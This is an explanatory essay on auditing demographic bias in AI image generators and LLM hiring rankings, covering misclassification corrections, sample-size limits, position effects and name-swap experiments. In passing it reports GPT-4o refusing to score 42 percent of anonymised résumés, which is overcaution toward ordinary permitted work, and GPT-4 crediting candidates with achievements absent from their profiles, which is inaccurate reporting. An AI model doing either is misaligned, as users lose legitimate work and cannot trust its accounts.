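Another option is to do without human labels. *Counting Under Disagreement* (2026) cites a method that estimates error rates from the labels of three or more models. Like Dawid and Skene's method, it uses only the labels themselves and assumes that errors are independent. That assumption is doubtful for race because different models have trouble with the same groups.

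If a claim is about what viewers see, the auditor does not need one true label for each image. The auditor can show each image in the sample to a viewer drawn at random from the population the claim is about. The correction then estimates the share of people whom an average viewer would call Latino. Disagreement between viewers widens the margin of error but does not pull the estimate toward one coder's standards. This method requires many viewers, so two members of the research team are not enough.

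## How much can coding errors change an audit's result?

Coders counting a group can miss people who belong to it, which lowers sensitivity, and can also include people who don't, which lowers specificity. An auditor with estimates of both rates can work out how much these mistakes raised or lowered the group's measured percentage.

### The formula and its inverse

If *p* is the true share of a group and *q* is the share that coders record, then

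q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the members whom the coders recognise. The second counts the other people whom they put in the group by mistake.

Suppose 19 percent of a population is Latino, and a generator matches this with 190 Latino people in 1,000 portraits. If the coders have a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98, they recognise 114 of the 190 and mistakenly label 16 of the other 810 people Latino, so they record 130, or 13 percent. An audit would wrongly report that the generator shows almost a third too few Latino people.

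Solving the formula for *p* gives

p = (q + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected share is (0.13 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.11 / 0.58, or 0.19. Rogan and Gladen published this correction, now called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains when the estimator fails. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, coders use the label equally often for members and non-members, so the labels contain no information about the true share. The estimator can also return a share below 0 or above 100 percent, which means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. For example, coders with a specificity of 0.98 should label about 2 percent of a set Latino even if nobody in it is Latino. If they record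 only 1 percent in a large set, their specificity must have been higher than 0.98.

The two kinds of mistake cancel out when a group's true share is (1 − specificity) / (2 − sensitivity − specificity). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula and applies the same correction to AI models that grade other models' answers. For the coders in the example, the share is 0.02 / 0.42, or 4.8 percent. They would overcount any smaller group and undercount any larger one.

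A corrected share is less precise than the raw one. The raw share of 13 percent has a margin of error of 2.1 points. Correcting it widens the margin to 3.6 points even if the auditor knows the error rates exactly. If the auditor estimated them from 50 Latino and 250 other faces, the margin is 6.2 points, and the corrected share could be anywhere from 13 to 25 percent. Many published intervals are too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the estimated error rates. Three of the four methods for calculating intervals in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* treat sensitivity and specificity as known.

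The share of a rare group is the hardest to correct, because a small error in specificity applies to nearly everyone in the set. In an HIV testing example from Edwards and colleagues, 5.3 percent of 225 pregnant women tested positive, but the corrected figure was 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from estimating the test's specificity on only 32 people without HIV.

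Generated faces have no true race, so an auditor has to define the "true share". It could be the share that a large, varied panel of viewers would record. An auditor comparing images with a workforce can instead ask what the coders would have recorded if the generator had copied the faces of real workers, whose self-reported race is on record.

### 1,000 American doctors

*Demographic Representation of Generative Artificial Intelligence Images of Physicians* (2024) compared images from five generators with 2023 figures from the Association of American Medical Colleges. Each generator produced 200 images, 50 for each of four prompts asking for the face or a photo of a doctor or physician in the United States.

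| | White | Black | Asian | Latino | Other or unclear | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 180 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 42 |
| Imagine AI Art Generator | 190 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Jasper Art | 108 | 57 | 29 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| Midjourney | 158 | 24 | 11 | 7 | 0 | 16 |
| Runway | 184 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All 1,000 images | 82.0% | 11.5% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 7.4% |
| US physicians | 63.1% | 5.8% | 21.0% | 7.1% | 3.1% | 37.7% |

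If the generators had matched the workforce, coding errors would have had to produce all of these gaps. In that case, 7.07 percent of the doctors would have been Latino. If the coders had labeled nobody Latino by mistake, their sensitivity would have been 1.1 / 7.07, or 0.16, meaning they missed 84 percent of the Latino doctors. Any false positives would lower the sensitivity further, because fewer of the 11 Latino labels would be correct. The next table gives the same calculation for each gap, assuming that coders made only the kind of mistake in the last column.

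| Group | Coded share | Workforce share | Mistakes needed to explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latino | 1.1% | 7.1% | coders missed 84% of Latino doctors |
| Women | 7.4% | 37.7% | coders missed 80% of women |
| Asian | 4.4% | 21.0% | coders missed 79% of Asian doctors |
| White | 82.0% | 63.1% | coders labelled 51% of non-White doctors White |
| Black | 11.5% | 5.8% | coders labelled 6% of other doctors Black |

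Coding errors could not plausibly account for the gender gap. Coders would have had to mistake four out of five women for men, and coders in other audits almost never disagree about gender.

Coders are also unlikely to miss 84 percent of Latino people, but they do miss many. The death investigators in New Mexico missed 26 percent. The rate may be higher for generated faces. Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, showed 19 volunteers 300 generated faces, 50 for each of six races named in the prompts. The volunteers recognised 97 percent of the Black faces, 96 percent of the Asian faces and 89 percent of the White faces. They labelled the Latino faces Middle Eastern about as often as Latino, so they recognised at most half. If the coders who labelled the doctors also recognised only half of the Latino people, the corrected Latino share would be 2.2 percent,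 still less than a third of the workforce figure.

The excess of White doctors is a little less certain than the last table suggests, because several plausible coding mistakes would add to it. If the images had matched the workforce and the coders had called every Latino and "other" doctor White, along with 3 percent of the Black doctors, they would have recorded 73 percent White. To reach 82 percent, they would also have had to call about four in ten Asian doctors White. That seems too many, although the Asian category included South Asian people, and Wei's volunteers often mistook Indian faces for Latino or Middle Eastern ones.

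The excess of Black doctors is the result that the fewest coding errors could explain. It also depends heavily on Jasper Art, which produced half of the doctors the coders labelled Black. The paper's discussion doesn't mention it.

### "No Latino physicians"

The paper also reports that three of the five generators produced no images of Latino physicians. More precisely, the coders labelled nobody Latino in those three sets of 200 images, which could happen even if other people would see a few of the doctors as Latino.

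If a generator shows four Latino-looking doctors in 200 images and coders have an independent 50% chance of recognising each one, there is a 1 in 16 chance that they miss all four. That chance is higher if the misses are correlated, as they will be when the generator gives all its Latino doctors light skin and straight brown hair.

The coders found no Latino physicians in the images from Jasper Art, which produced the most varied doctors of the five generators. But they put six of its doctors in the category for people of another or undeterminable race. If a different team had coded those six as Latino, the share of Latino physicians would have been 3 percent instead of zero.

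The zeros are good evidence that these generators show a smaller share of Latino doctors than the workforce has. If 7.1 percent of a generator's doctors were Latino and coders recognised half of them, the chance of finding none in 200 images would be less than 1 in 1,000. However, the zeros are poor evidence that the generators never show Latino doctors.

### Self-reported workers and perceived images

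Workforce figures on race are mostly self-reported, though the physician study doesn't state how the AAMC collected its figures. In the example with 190 Latino people in 1,000 portraits, the whole gap came from comparing coders' labels with self-reported figures. A fairer comparison would use the number of real workers whom strangers would label Latino, which the first formula gives if *p* is the self-reported share.

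If the New Mexico investigators had labelled America's doctors, they would have recognised 74.4 percent of the Latino doctors and wrongly labelled 1.95 percent of the others as Latino. They would have counted 7.1 percent of all doctors as Latino (0.0707 × 0.744 + 0.9293 × 0.0195 = 0.071), which matches the self-reported share because the two kinds of error cancel out at that share. The coders of the generated doctors can't have mislabelled that many people as Latino, since they labelled only 1.1 percent Latino in total. With no false positives, the benchmark would fall to 5.3 percent at the same sensitivity and to 3.5 percent at a sensitivity of one half.

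Adjusting the benchmark makes more sense than adjusting the image counts, because real doctors have a self-reported race that coders can get wrong. The most direct method is to have the same coders label photographs of real doctors, perhaps from hospital websites, mixed in with the generated images. If the coders miss Latino doctors equally often in both sets, a generator that copied the workforce would show no gap from the adjusted benchmark. The photographs would need to be a fair sample of the workforce, which hospital websites may not provide.

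Benchmarks can also have gaps. The physician study removed about 100,000 of the 986,000 doctors in the AAMC figures because their race was unknown. If none of them were Latino, the Latino share of the workforce would be 6.4 percent instead of 7.1.

The mismatch is greater for a global audit because no worldwide statistics on race exist. Wei and colleagues assigned most countries' populations to a single race and used census figures for mixed countries such as the United States and Canada. They put all of Latin America in the category "Others", although many people there would look White to a stranger. Their benchmark was therefore about 11 percent White, which is probably too low for a count based on appearance. This error hardly matters for the three generators whose faces were more than 80 percent White, but it could matter for a generator whose faces were 15 or 20 percent White.

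### Errors that differ between occupations

Many audits compare two sets of images with each other instead of with a benchmark. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, coding errors shrink the difference:

recorded gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the error rates from the first example, the multiplier is 0.58. Two occupations that are 30 and 10 percent Latino would appear to be 19.4 and 7.8 percent Latino, so a 20-point gap would shrink to 11.6 points. Apart from chance variation, a gap that an audit finds is therefore probably smaller than the true gap.

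Differential misclassification, in which the error rates differ between the two sets, can create a gap where none exists. Suppose 19 percent of both the builders and the doctors are Latino. Coders recognise 75 percent of the Latino builders but only 50 percent of the Latino doctors, perhaps because of their clothes. They also mislabel 5 percent of the other builders and 2 percent of the other doctors as Latino. They would then record 18.3 percent of the builders and 11.1 percent of the doctors as Latino, a gap of about seven percentage points that comes entirely from the coding.

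In this example, each percentage point of difference in the false-positive rate adds 0.81 points to the gap, compared with 0.19 for sensitivity. For an auditor studying a small group, it is therefore a bigger concern if coders mistake other people for Latino because of a hard hat than if they miss a few Latino doctors because of a white coat.

With more than two categories, coding errors can also create a gap between occupations even if coders misclassify each group at the same rate in both. Suppose one occupation is 60 percent White, 30 percent Latino and 10 percent Black, and another is 60 percent White, 10 percent Latino and 30 percent Black. Coders who record 40 percent of Latino people as White, and make no other errors, would record 72 percent White in the first and 64 percent in the second. The first figure is higher because that occupation has more Latino people for the coders to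 misclassify.

Wei and colleagues checked their audit for differential error. They had eight generators make 56,000 faces from a neutral prompt and six prompts that named an emotion, then labeled the faces with the FairFace classifier. With the word "disgusted" in the prompt, the White share rose from 49.0 to 81.4 percent and the Asian share fell from 26.3 to 2.1 percent. To test whether strong expressions made the classifier mislabel faces, the team generated another 4,000 faces per emotion with the race, gender and age stated in the prompt. FairFace labeled at most 2 percent of the faces prompted as Asian as White under any emotion, so such errors can't explain the fall in the Asian share.

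FairFace recognised 70 percent of the White faces with happy expressions, 72 percent of the angry ones and 80 percent of the disgusted ones. Recognising more White faces when they look disgusted will inflate the White count for that emotion, although Wei and colleagues take these figures as a sign that the classifier did not inflate White counts for negative emotions. A ten-point rise in sensitivity can add at most ten points to the White share, so most of the 32-point increase remains if FairFace handled neutral faces much like happy ones.

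The 80 percent figure also can't be right for the faces in the audit. A classifier that correctly labels 80 percent of White faces would normally label at most 80 percent of a set White, even if every face in it were White, but FairFace labelled 81.4 percent White. The check used equal numbers of faces from each gender and each of five age groups, while the disgusted faces in the audit were more often male and middle-aged. FairFace may recognise middle-aged White men more reliably than White children, for example. Auditors therefore can't assume that error rates measured on one mix of faces hold for another.

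### Accurate classifiers, wrong proportions

Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, tested how closely classifiers' counts match human counts. They collected about 9,000 faces from each of two older generators, StyleGAN2 and StyleSwin, and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. Four crowd workers labelled each image, and the team treated the majority label as the truth. They then had several classifiers count the women.

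| Generator and classifier | Sensitivity for women / men | Women, by people | Women, by classifier | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ResNet-18 | 94.7% / 98.3% | 64.2% | 61.0% | 63.8% |
| StyleGAN2, VGG-16 | 80.1% / 91.9% | 64.2% | 53.2% | 63.6% |
| Stable Diffusion ("an individual"), CLIP | 99.8% / 97.5% | 18.6% | 20.3% | 18.7% |
| Stable Diffusion ("a person"), CLIP | 99.8% / 97.5% | 54.8% | 55.6% | 54.8% |

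The first classifier was right about 97 percent of the time, yet the share it measured was 3.2 percentage points too low. The paper reports this as an error of 4.98 percent because it divides the difference by the true share. The same calculation turns CLIP's 1.7-point error for "an individual" into 9.14 percent. Errors can cancel out, as in the fourth row, where the same classifier was off by less than a point when the split was nearly even.

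An 11-point error like VGG-16's can change an audit's conclusion by making a generator that favours women look almost balanced. An error of two or three points seldom matters in an audit that finds 93 percent men. In these data, the prompt mattered far more than the classifier. Replacing "an individual" with "a person" raised the share of women from 18.6 to 54.8 percent.

The correction, called CLEAM (Classifier Error-Aware Measurement), is algebraically the same as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For the ResNet-18 count, it gives (0.610 − 0.017) / (0.947 − 0.017), or 63.8 percent. With three or more categories, the auditor solves a system of equations, one for each label. In the occupation that coders recorded as 72 percent White and 18 percent Latino, the corrected shares are 18 / 0.6 = 30 percent Latino and 72 − 0.4 × 30 = 60 percent White.

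Teo and colleagues argue that classifier error casts doubt on earlier claims that generators had been made fairer, because some of the improvements were under 1 percent. Their appendix suggests that the error is less of a problem when the same classifier measures both versions of a generator. They re-examined a method for making a generator's output more balanced, which reduced the more common gender's share from 72.7 to 68.0 percent by the raw counts and from 73.8 to 69.0 percent by the corrected counts. The improvement was nearly the same because the classifier's errors affected both versions about equally. For hair colour, where the classifier was less accurate, correction changed the share itself more, from 72.9 to 80.3 percent.

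CLEAM's confidence intervals are calculated as if the classifier's error rates were known exactly, so they are somewhat too narrow. The test was also easy, because all four workers gave the same label to at least 97 percent of the images and the team discarded those that the workers found unidentifiable. Coders labeling race would rarely agree that often.

*Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo and Cheung, 2021) described a "pinching effect", in which a poor classifier makes a balanced generator look slightly unbalanced and a completely one-sided generator look less one-sided. With the ResNet-18 error rates, a generator that produced only men would appear to produce 1.7 percent women, and one that produced equal numbers of men and women would appear to produce 48 percent women.

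Later work has dealt mainly with uncertainty. Lee and colleagues account for uncertainty in the error rates when calculating their intervals. They also show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works if the human-coded sample has a different mix of groups from the full set, as long as the error rates are the same in both. This helps with rare groups, because the auditor can include more of them in the sample. In the example with 50 Latino and 250 other faces, checking about 135 and 165 instead would reduce the margin of error from 6.2 to 5.4 points. *Fairness is in the details* accounts for the classifier's errors in significance tests, such as a test of whether men and women in a dataset have the same range of skin types.

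Corrections can still mislead in a close comparison. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without a reason to think it fits them all. Suppose 10 percent of the people in each of two generators' images are Latino, and an auditor corrects both counts with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98. If the real sensitivity was 0.65 for one generator and 0.55 for the other, the corrected shares would be 10.9 and 9.1 percent, and the audit would rank one generator above the other even though their true shares are equal.

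### How bad would the coding have to be?

Most audits don't report sensitivity or specificity, so readers can't correct the results. They can still work out how bad the coding would have to be to explain a finding away:

1. Assume that the finding is wrong and that the true share equals the benchmark.
2. If the audit found too few people from a group, divide the coded share by the benchmark. The result is the highest sensitivity that could explain the gap.
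3. If it found too many, subtract the benchmark from the coded share and divide by one minus the benchmark. The result is the smallest share of other people whom coders must have added by mistake.
4. Compare the answer with how often people make that mistake about that group.

When a group's share differs between two sets of images, dividing the smaller share by the larger gives the sensitivity at which missed group members alone would explain the difference. This is the coders' sensitivity in the set with the smaller share, assuming they recognised every group member in the other set.

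| Finding | Shares compared | Coding that would explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer women for "competent person" than for "person" (Würzburg) | 23.4% and 73.4% | coders missed 68% of women, only when the prompt was "competent person" |
| Few young Black women (Wei and colleagues) | 1.3% and 5.3% | the classifier missed 75% of them |
| Too few men among doctors (Fordham) | 47.5% and about 63% | the coder took 25% of men for women |
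| Fewer ophthalmologists over 50 in generated images than in search results | 18% and 28% | coders missed about 36% of older people, only in generated images |

The first three would require implausible mistakes, but the last might not, because generated faces tend to have smooth skin even when the hair is grey, and the coders' kappa for age was only 0.66 in that set.

Small problems can together weaken a finding. Coders found only 11 Latino doctors, so the share they would have found in many more images could be as high as 2.0 percent. The workforce share could be as low as 6.4 percent, if no doctor of unknown race was Latino. If both were true, coders would have had to miss 69 percent of Latino doctors, instead of 84 percent, for the images to match the workforce, so the finding would still hold but by a smaller margin.

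One way to estimate sensitivity is to test coders on images whose prompts name the race. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) tests three classifiers this way, using 1,832 faces from prompts like "a group of three Black women". The paper describes the labels as certain, but a generator may ignore part of a prompt. It may also exaggerate typical features when the prompt names a race, which would make the test faces easier to code than those in the audit.

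Coding errors can also hide a difference. In the study of critical care physicians, coders classified 43.3 percent of Midjourney's doctors for adult patients as non-White, close to the workforce's 45.6 percent. If the coders had misclassified one in five non-White doctors as White and made no other mistakes, the true share would have been 54 percent, and Midjourney would have overrepresented non-White doctors.

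## What can an AI-generated ranking of candidates show about bias?

Some audits ask an AI model to choose people rather than generate images. The auditor gives the model a set of job candidates, asks for the best five, and counts the men and women among them. Gender is often easier to code from names than from faces. But a selection of only five can look lopsided by chance, and the model may choose candidates because of where they appear in the list it was given, regardless of their gender or race.

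### Sixteen shortlists and 80 images

Bano, Gunatilake and Hoda (2025), in *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?*, audited both rankings and images. The three researchers, from Australia's national science agency and Monash University, tested GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in five steps:

1. Each model wrote 50 short profiles of software engineers. The prompt asked for a mix of genders, ethnicities, faiths and locations.
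2. The researchers added a copy of each profile with the gender reversed, which gave 100 named profiles per model. They also made a gender-neutral set of 50, with codes such as "P1" instead of names and "they" instead of "he" or "she".
3. Each model wrote recommendations for the candidates, based on real advertisements for four jobs, from junior to lead software engineer.
4. The model chose a top five for each job, then a single best candidate, and explained its choices. It did this separately for the named and gender-neutral profiles.
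5. The model generated a picture of each person in the top fives. Both GPT-4 and Copilot used DALL-E 3 for this.

This produced 16 shortlists and 80 images. Two authors independently coded the images for apparent gender, race, skin tone, age, clothing, religious symbols, body shape, visible disability and world region, and settled their disagreements with the third author's help. One author coded the text, and the other two reviewed the results.

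The paper reports no agreement coefficient for either task. Its limitations section covers the models' training data, the prompts and the choice of models, but not the coders' subjectivity. The researchers published a dataset, but readers could calculate kappa from it only if it includes both coders' first labels.

### Five places are too few

Bano and colleagues conclude that both models preferred male and Caucasian profiles, particularly for senior roles. The table shows how many men were in each top five.

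| | Junior | Engineer | Senior | Lead | Men in total | Best candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, named | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 12 of 20 | 3 men, 1 woman |
| GPT-4, gender-neutral | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 of 20 | 1 man, 3 women |
| Copilot, named | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 13 of 20 | 4 women |
| Copilot, gender-neutral | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 15 of 20 | 2 men, 2 women |

The paper labels all 16 shortlists as biased toward men or women. But nine of them have a 3–2 split, which is as even as five places allow. In their notes on GPT-4's named shortlist for lead engineer, the researchers described the 3–2 split as "kind of fair", although the results table lists it as biased toward men.

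A model that picked five people at random from 50 men and 50 women would produce a 4–1 or 5–0 split about 36 percent of the time. On average, 16 such shortlists would include about ten 3–2 splits, five 4–1 splits and one 5–0 split, and the study found nine, five and two.

Men took 47 of the 80 places. If a coin toss decided each place, a split at least that uneven would occur about 15 percent of the time. Copilot's gender-neutral shortlists were the most uneven, with 15 men in 20 places. With coin tosses, about 4 percent of sets would be at least that uneven, but an auditor who looks at four sets would have about a 15 percent chance of finding at least one. The same person can also appear on several shortlists, which makes uneven totals more likely than these percentages.

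None of this shows that the models treated men and women equally. If a model gave men 60 percent of the places, an auditor would need about 200 places, or 40 shortlists, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the imbalance. Bano and colleagues had only four shortlists for each model and type of profile.

The counts also don't support the claim about senior roles. Men took 23 of the 40 places for the senior and lead jobs and 24 of the 40 for the other two jobs. Ten of the 16 best candidates were women, including five of the eight for the senior and lead jobs.

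The evidence on race is weaker. The paper reports that GPT-4's named shortlists favoured people from countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, but it doesn't report how many of the 100 profiles came from those countries. Without that figure, readers can't tell whether GPT-4 selected Western candidates disproportionately or had written many Western profiles to begin with.

### Why Copilot chose a woman four times

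Copilot chose a woman as the best named candidate for all four jobs, although men outnumbered women on each of those shortlists. Bano and colleagues noticed that this happened because Copilot chose the first person on its shortlist in all eight of its final decisions. If it had been equally likely to choose any of the five candidates, the chance of choosing the first every time would have been 1 in 390,625. Its choice of four women is therefore no evidence that it prefers women.

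Copilot may have already ranked the people on its shortlists, in which case choosing the first person would only repeat that ranking. The researchers doubt this because Copilot often passed over better-qualified people. An auditor could check by shuffling the five names and asking Copilot to choose again.

The researchers' prompt may also have influenced which candidates won. The first of its two example profiles was of Aisha Khan, a senior software engineer in Dubai with ten years of experience, and both models reused her name. Nine of the 16 winners were women whom the paper either describes as Muslim and Middle Eastern or places in Dubai. The example is also much longer than the 200 characters the prompt suggested for each profile, so a model that copied it would have had more reasons to choose Khan than most other candidates.

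The other seven winners were six men and one woman. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven one time in eight, so this is weak evidence of a preference for men.

### Candidates without names

GPT-4's gender-neutral shortlists leaned toward women, and Copilot's leaned toward men. The table classifies candidates as men or women based on their original profiles, but the profiles given to the models referred to them only by labels such as "P17" and the pronoun "they". The results are therefore hard to interpret as gender bias, because the models had no direct information about gender.

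Apart from chance and list order, the profiles themselves could skew a ranking. If GPT-4 gave the women it invented more experience than the men, a ranking based only on experience would favour women. That skew would reflect how GPT-4 writes profiles, and an auditor could test for it by comparing the qualifications of the men and women in the original profiles.

Some clues to gender may also have remained. The researchers invited the models to include details such as marital status and parenthood, which can suggest a gender even without a name. Captions in the paper identify two people from the gender-neutral sets as "Fatima Ali" and "James Anderson". The researchers may have traced the codes back to the original names, but if the models saw those names, the profiles weren't neutral.

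A résumé can still contain a lot of information about ethnicity after the name is removed. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) tested anonymised résumés containing subtle social and cultural markers of eight groups (men and women of four ethnicities). When models compared the candidates directly, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.32, while Indian candidates averaged about 6.6. Gender made a smaller difference than ethnicity.

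### Pictures of the people chosen

The images of named candidates are not independent evidence of gender bias. If GPT-4 selects Daniel Smith and then generates an image of him, the image will almost certainly show a man. GPT-4's images showed mostly women for the junior job and mostly men for the other three, the same pattern as in its shortlists. Counting the men in both would count the same selections twice.

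The images from gender-neutral profiles are more informative. GPT-4 produced no women in that set, although 13 of the 20 people on the shortlists had originally been women. If the images were independent, even a generator that drew men 80 percent of the time would produce 20 men in a row only about 1 percent of the time. Images from the same conversation may resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than this calculation implies. Coding errors are unlikely to explain the absence of women, because coders rarely disagree about gender.

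The findings on race depend much more on the coders. Each model drew only five people per job from each type of profile, so relabelling one person would change a percentage by 20 points. If the coders disagreed about race as often as those who labelled the hospital executives, they would have disagreed on about 12 of the 80 images. Disagreement on that many images could easily change a finding that White people were more common in senior jobs.

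The coders also seem to have known the candidates' names. The paper describes many non-Caucasian candidates as having "whitewashed" features, a judgement that requires some idea of how the person should have looked. The named candidate GPT-4 rated best for the junior job was a woman described as Muslim and Middle Eastern, yet the coders found no Middle Eastern people among its images of named candidates. DALL-E may have made her look White or South Asian, or the coders may have read an ambiguous face that way.

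Copilot refused to draw two of the named candidates, and its images from gender-neutral profiles included a pig, a cat and a football, so the coders had fewer than 80 people to label. The paper doesn't give percentages for any of the groups.

### Whether a choice was "justified"

Bano and colleagues judged whether a model had chosen well by counting how many of a job's requirements each candidate met, then graded the model's explanation as poorly, moderately or highly justified. This coding is also subjective. For example, the advertisement for lead engineer required "hands-on experience with Cloud services (AWS, Azure)". One coder might accept a "senior engineer specialising in cloud computing", while another might want the profile to mention AWS or Azure.

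The grading would be more convincing if two people had done it independently, without knowing the candidates' genders. Even a clearly poor choice doesn't necessarily show gender bias, because the model may pass over better-qualified men and women equally often.

Some of the study's findings don't depend on fine judgements. Copilot always chose the first person on its shortlist, and GPT-4 drew only men when it was given no names. GPT-4 also credited candidates with achievements that were not in their profiles, such as one man's "active engagement in tech meetups", which anyone can check by comparing its text with the profiles. The claims that the models' rankings favoured men and that their images linked race with seniority need many more shortlists and images to support them.

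### Working out who is on a list

When a model recommends real people, an auditor can look them up. Their websites may state their pronouns or describe their background, which is better evidence of identity than a coder's impression. But this takes time, and many people don't publish this information. If the auditor uses photographs instead, they are again recording perceived attributes. People with little online presence are also the most likely to be missing from the results, and they may differ from the others in race or gender.

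Inferring gender and race from names is faster than hand-coding. *Who Gets Recommended?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and GLM-4 to name 50 important scholars in each of four fields of AI. It used software to infer the scholars' race and gender, and compared the results with lists that experts had compiled partly from citation counts. It found no significant differences in gender, race or country.

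The result for race is weak because the name tools often disagreed. When Tian and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other methods, kappa was 0.56 to 0.68 for one and 0.33 to 0.38 for the other. They counted a kappa above 0.6 as a pass and wrote that the method with the higher kappas "mostly passed", but it passed for only two of the four sets of scholars. Random labelling errors shrink differences between lists, so a real racial gap could have gone unnoticed.

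The methods agreed perfectly on gender, but only after the researchers excluded ambiguous names and names the software couldn't classify. This is like measuring agreement between coders after excluding the faces that were hardest to code.

Excluding names can also affect some ethnic groups more than others. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026) tested whether 36 AI models recognised thousands of people and things, including researchers. Among computer science professors, the models' recognition rate was 8.5 percentage points higher for people with men's names than for people with women's names. But gender-guesser, the tool used to infer gender, relies mostly on Western names and can't classify most Chinese and Korean names written in the Latin alphabet, so the sample leans toward people with Western names, as Li and Shi acknowledge.

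A tool that infers gender from names can miss a change in the share of women if it drops every East Asian name. Suppose an expert list has 100 scholars. Fifty have Western names, including 15 women, and 50 have East Asian names, including 10 women. Women make up 25 percent of the list, but the tool counts only the Western names and reports 30 percent. If an AI model's list replaces all ten East Asian women with East Asian men, the true share falls to 15 percent, but the tool still reports 30.

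Auditors should therefore report how many people they couldn't classify in each list. They could also look up a random sample of those people.

### Changing only the name

A better way to test whether a model prefers men or women is to give it profiles that differ only in the name. The auditor decides beforehand which names stand for men and which for women, so nobody has to code the people the model chooses. Economists used this method on employers long before language models existed. In an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

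Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, had five models score 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format from 1 to 10 for two jobs. Each résumé appeared under 12 women's names and 12 men's names, always with the surname Sato. Résumés with women's names scored an average of 0.16 points higher than those with men's names (95 percent confidence interval 0.12 to 0.20). The difference is small, but it could decide who makes a shortlist when many candidates have similar scores. GPT-4o showed the largest preference for women's names, and Llama 3.3 showed no significant preference.

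Telling the models to ignore gender made no meaningful difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, which is unsurprising because the names distinguished the men's résumés from the women's. However, GPT-4o refused to score 42 percent of the résumés once a placeholder replaced the name.

When a model compares candidates side by side, the auditor also has to separate gender from order. Suppose a model chooses the woman 70 percent of the time when she comes first and 40 percent when she comes second. If *a* and *b* are these two shares, then

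preference for women = (a + b)/2 − 0.5

preference for the first candidate = (a − b)/2

The model therefore favours women by 5 percentage points and the first candidate by 15. An auditor who always listed the woman first would find that the model chose her 70 percent of the time, and would greatly overestimate its preference for women. For a model that always chooses the first candidate, as Copilot did, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, so the formula correctly gives no preference for women.

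In *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*, Rozado (2025) tested 22 models with paired comparisons. Each model was given the same two CVs twice, with the man's and woman's names swapped the second time, so neither name always had the better CV. According to Hoffstedde and colleagues, nearly all the models chose women more often than men.

When a list is too long to try every order, an auditor can shuffle the candidates many times and average the results. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which shuffling and averaging substantially reduced the effect of position. Much of the research on position in comparison tasks used only a few short options, so less is known about long lists of full résumés.

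Bano and colleagues had most of the materials for such an experiment, because they had written a male and a female version of every profile. For each run, they could have randomly chosen the male version of 25 profiles and the female version of the other 25, shuffled all 50, and asked the model for a top five. Over many runs, every profile would have appeared about equally often as a man and as a woman. With 40 runs per model and job, they would probably have detected a 60–40 preference, and with about 160 runs, a 55–45 preference. More runs would make the result more precise for those 50 profiles, but testing whether it applies more widely would require new profiles and jobs.

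### What a name carries

Name-swap experiments remove the need to code outputs, but they depend on what people and models associate with each name. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) chose 40 names that surveyed Americans had most consistently associated with a particular race. They put each name into 42 prompts asking for advice, such as what salary to offer someone or how much to pay for their bicycle, and ran each combination 100 times. The answers were numbers, so nobody had to judge whether one reply was more favourable than another.

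Names associated with Black women received the worst outcomes overall. When the prompt included a relevant number, such as the person's previous salary, the gaps disappeared in most scenarios. This suggests that names matter most when a model has little other information. The results differ from those of Rozado and of Hoffstedde and colleagues, who found that women's names had an advantage, so a preference in one task may not apply to another.

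Salinas and colleagues say that they measured the effect of names, not of race. Many Black Americans have names that don't suggest a race, and a model that reads only the name may treat them no differently from White people. Names that a model doesn't associate with the intended race also shrink the measured gap, just as coding errors do. If a model associates 80 percent of the chosen "Black" names and 10 percent of the "White" names with Black people, the measured gap will be only 70 percent as large as the gap between names with clear associations.

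Names also suggest age and social class. The Japanese names came from a study of children born between 2008 and 2022, the oldest of whom turn 18 in 2026, so the names may seem odd on a finance manager's résumé. That affects both men and women, but not necessarily equally. Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi (2025), in *Who Gets the Callback?*, avoided names because they can signal social class. They showed six models 332,044 Indian job advertisements and asked which of two equally qualified candidates to interview, "Mr. X" or "Ms. X", alternating the order as a check. The share of women chosen ranged from 1.4 to 87.3 percent across the models.

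Those differences may look larger than they are, because a slight preference can decide nearly every choice between two otherwise identical candidates. A scoring task would show that the preference is slight. The question also draws attention to gender in a way that an ordinary résumé doesn't.

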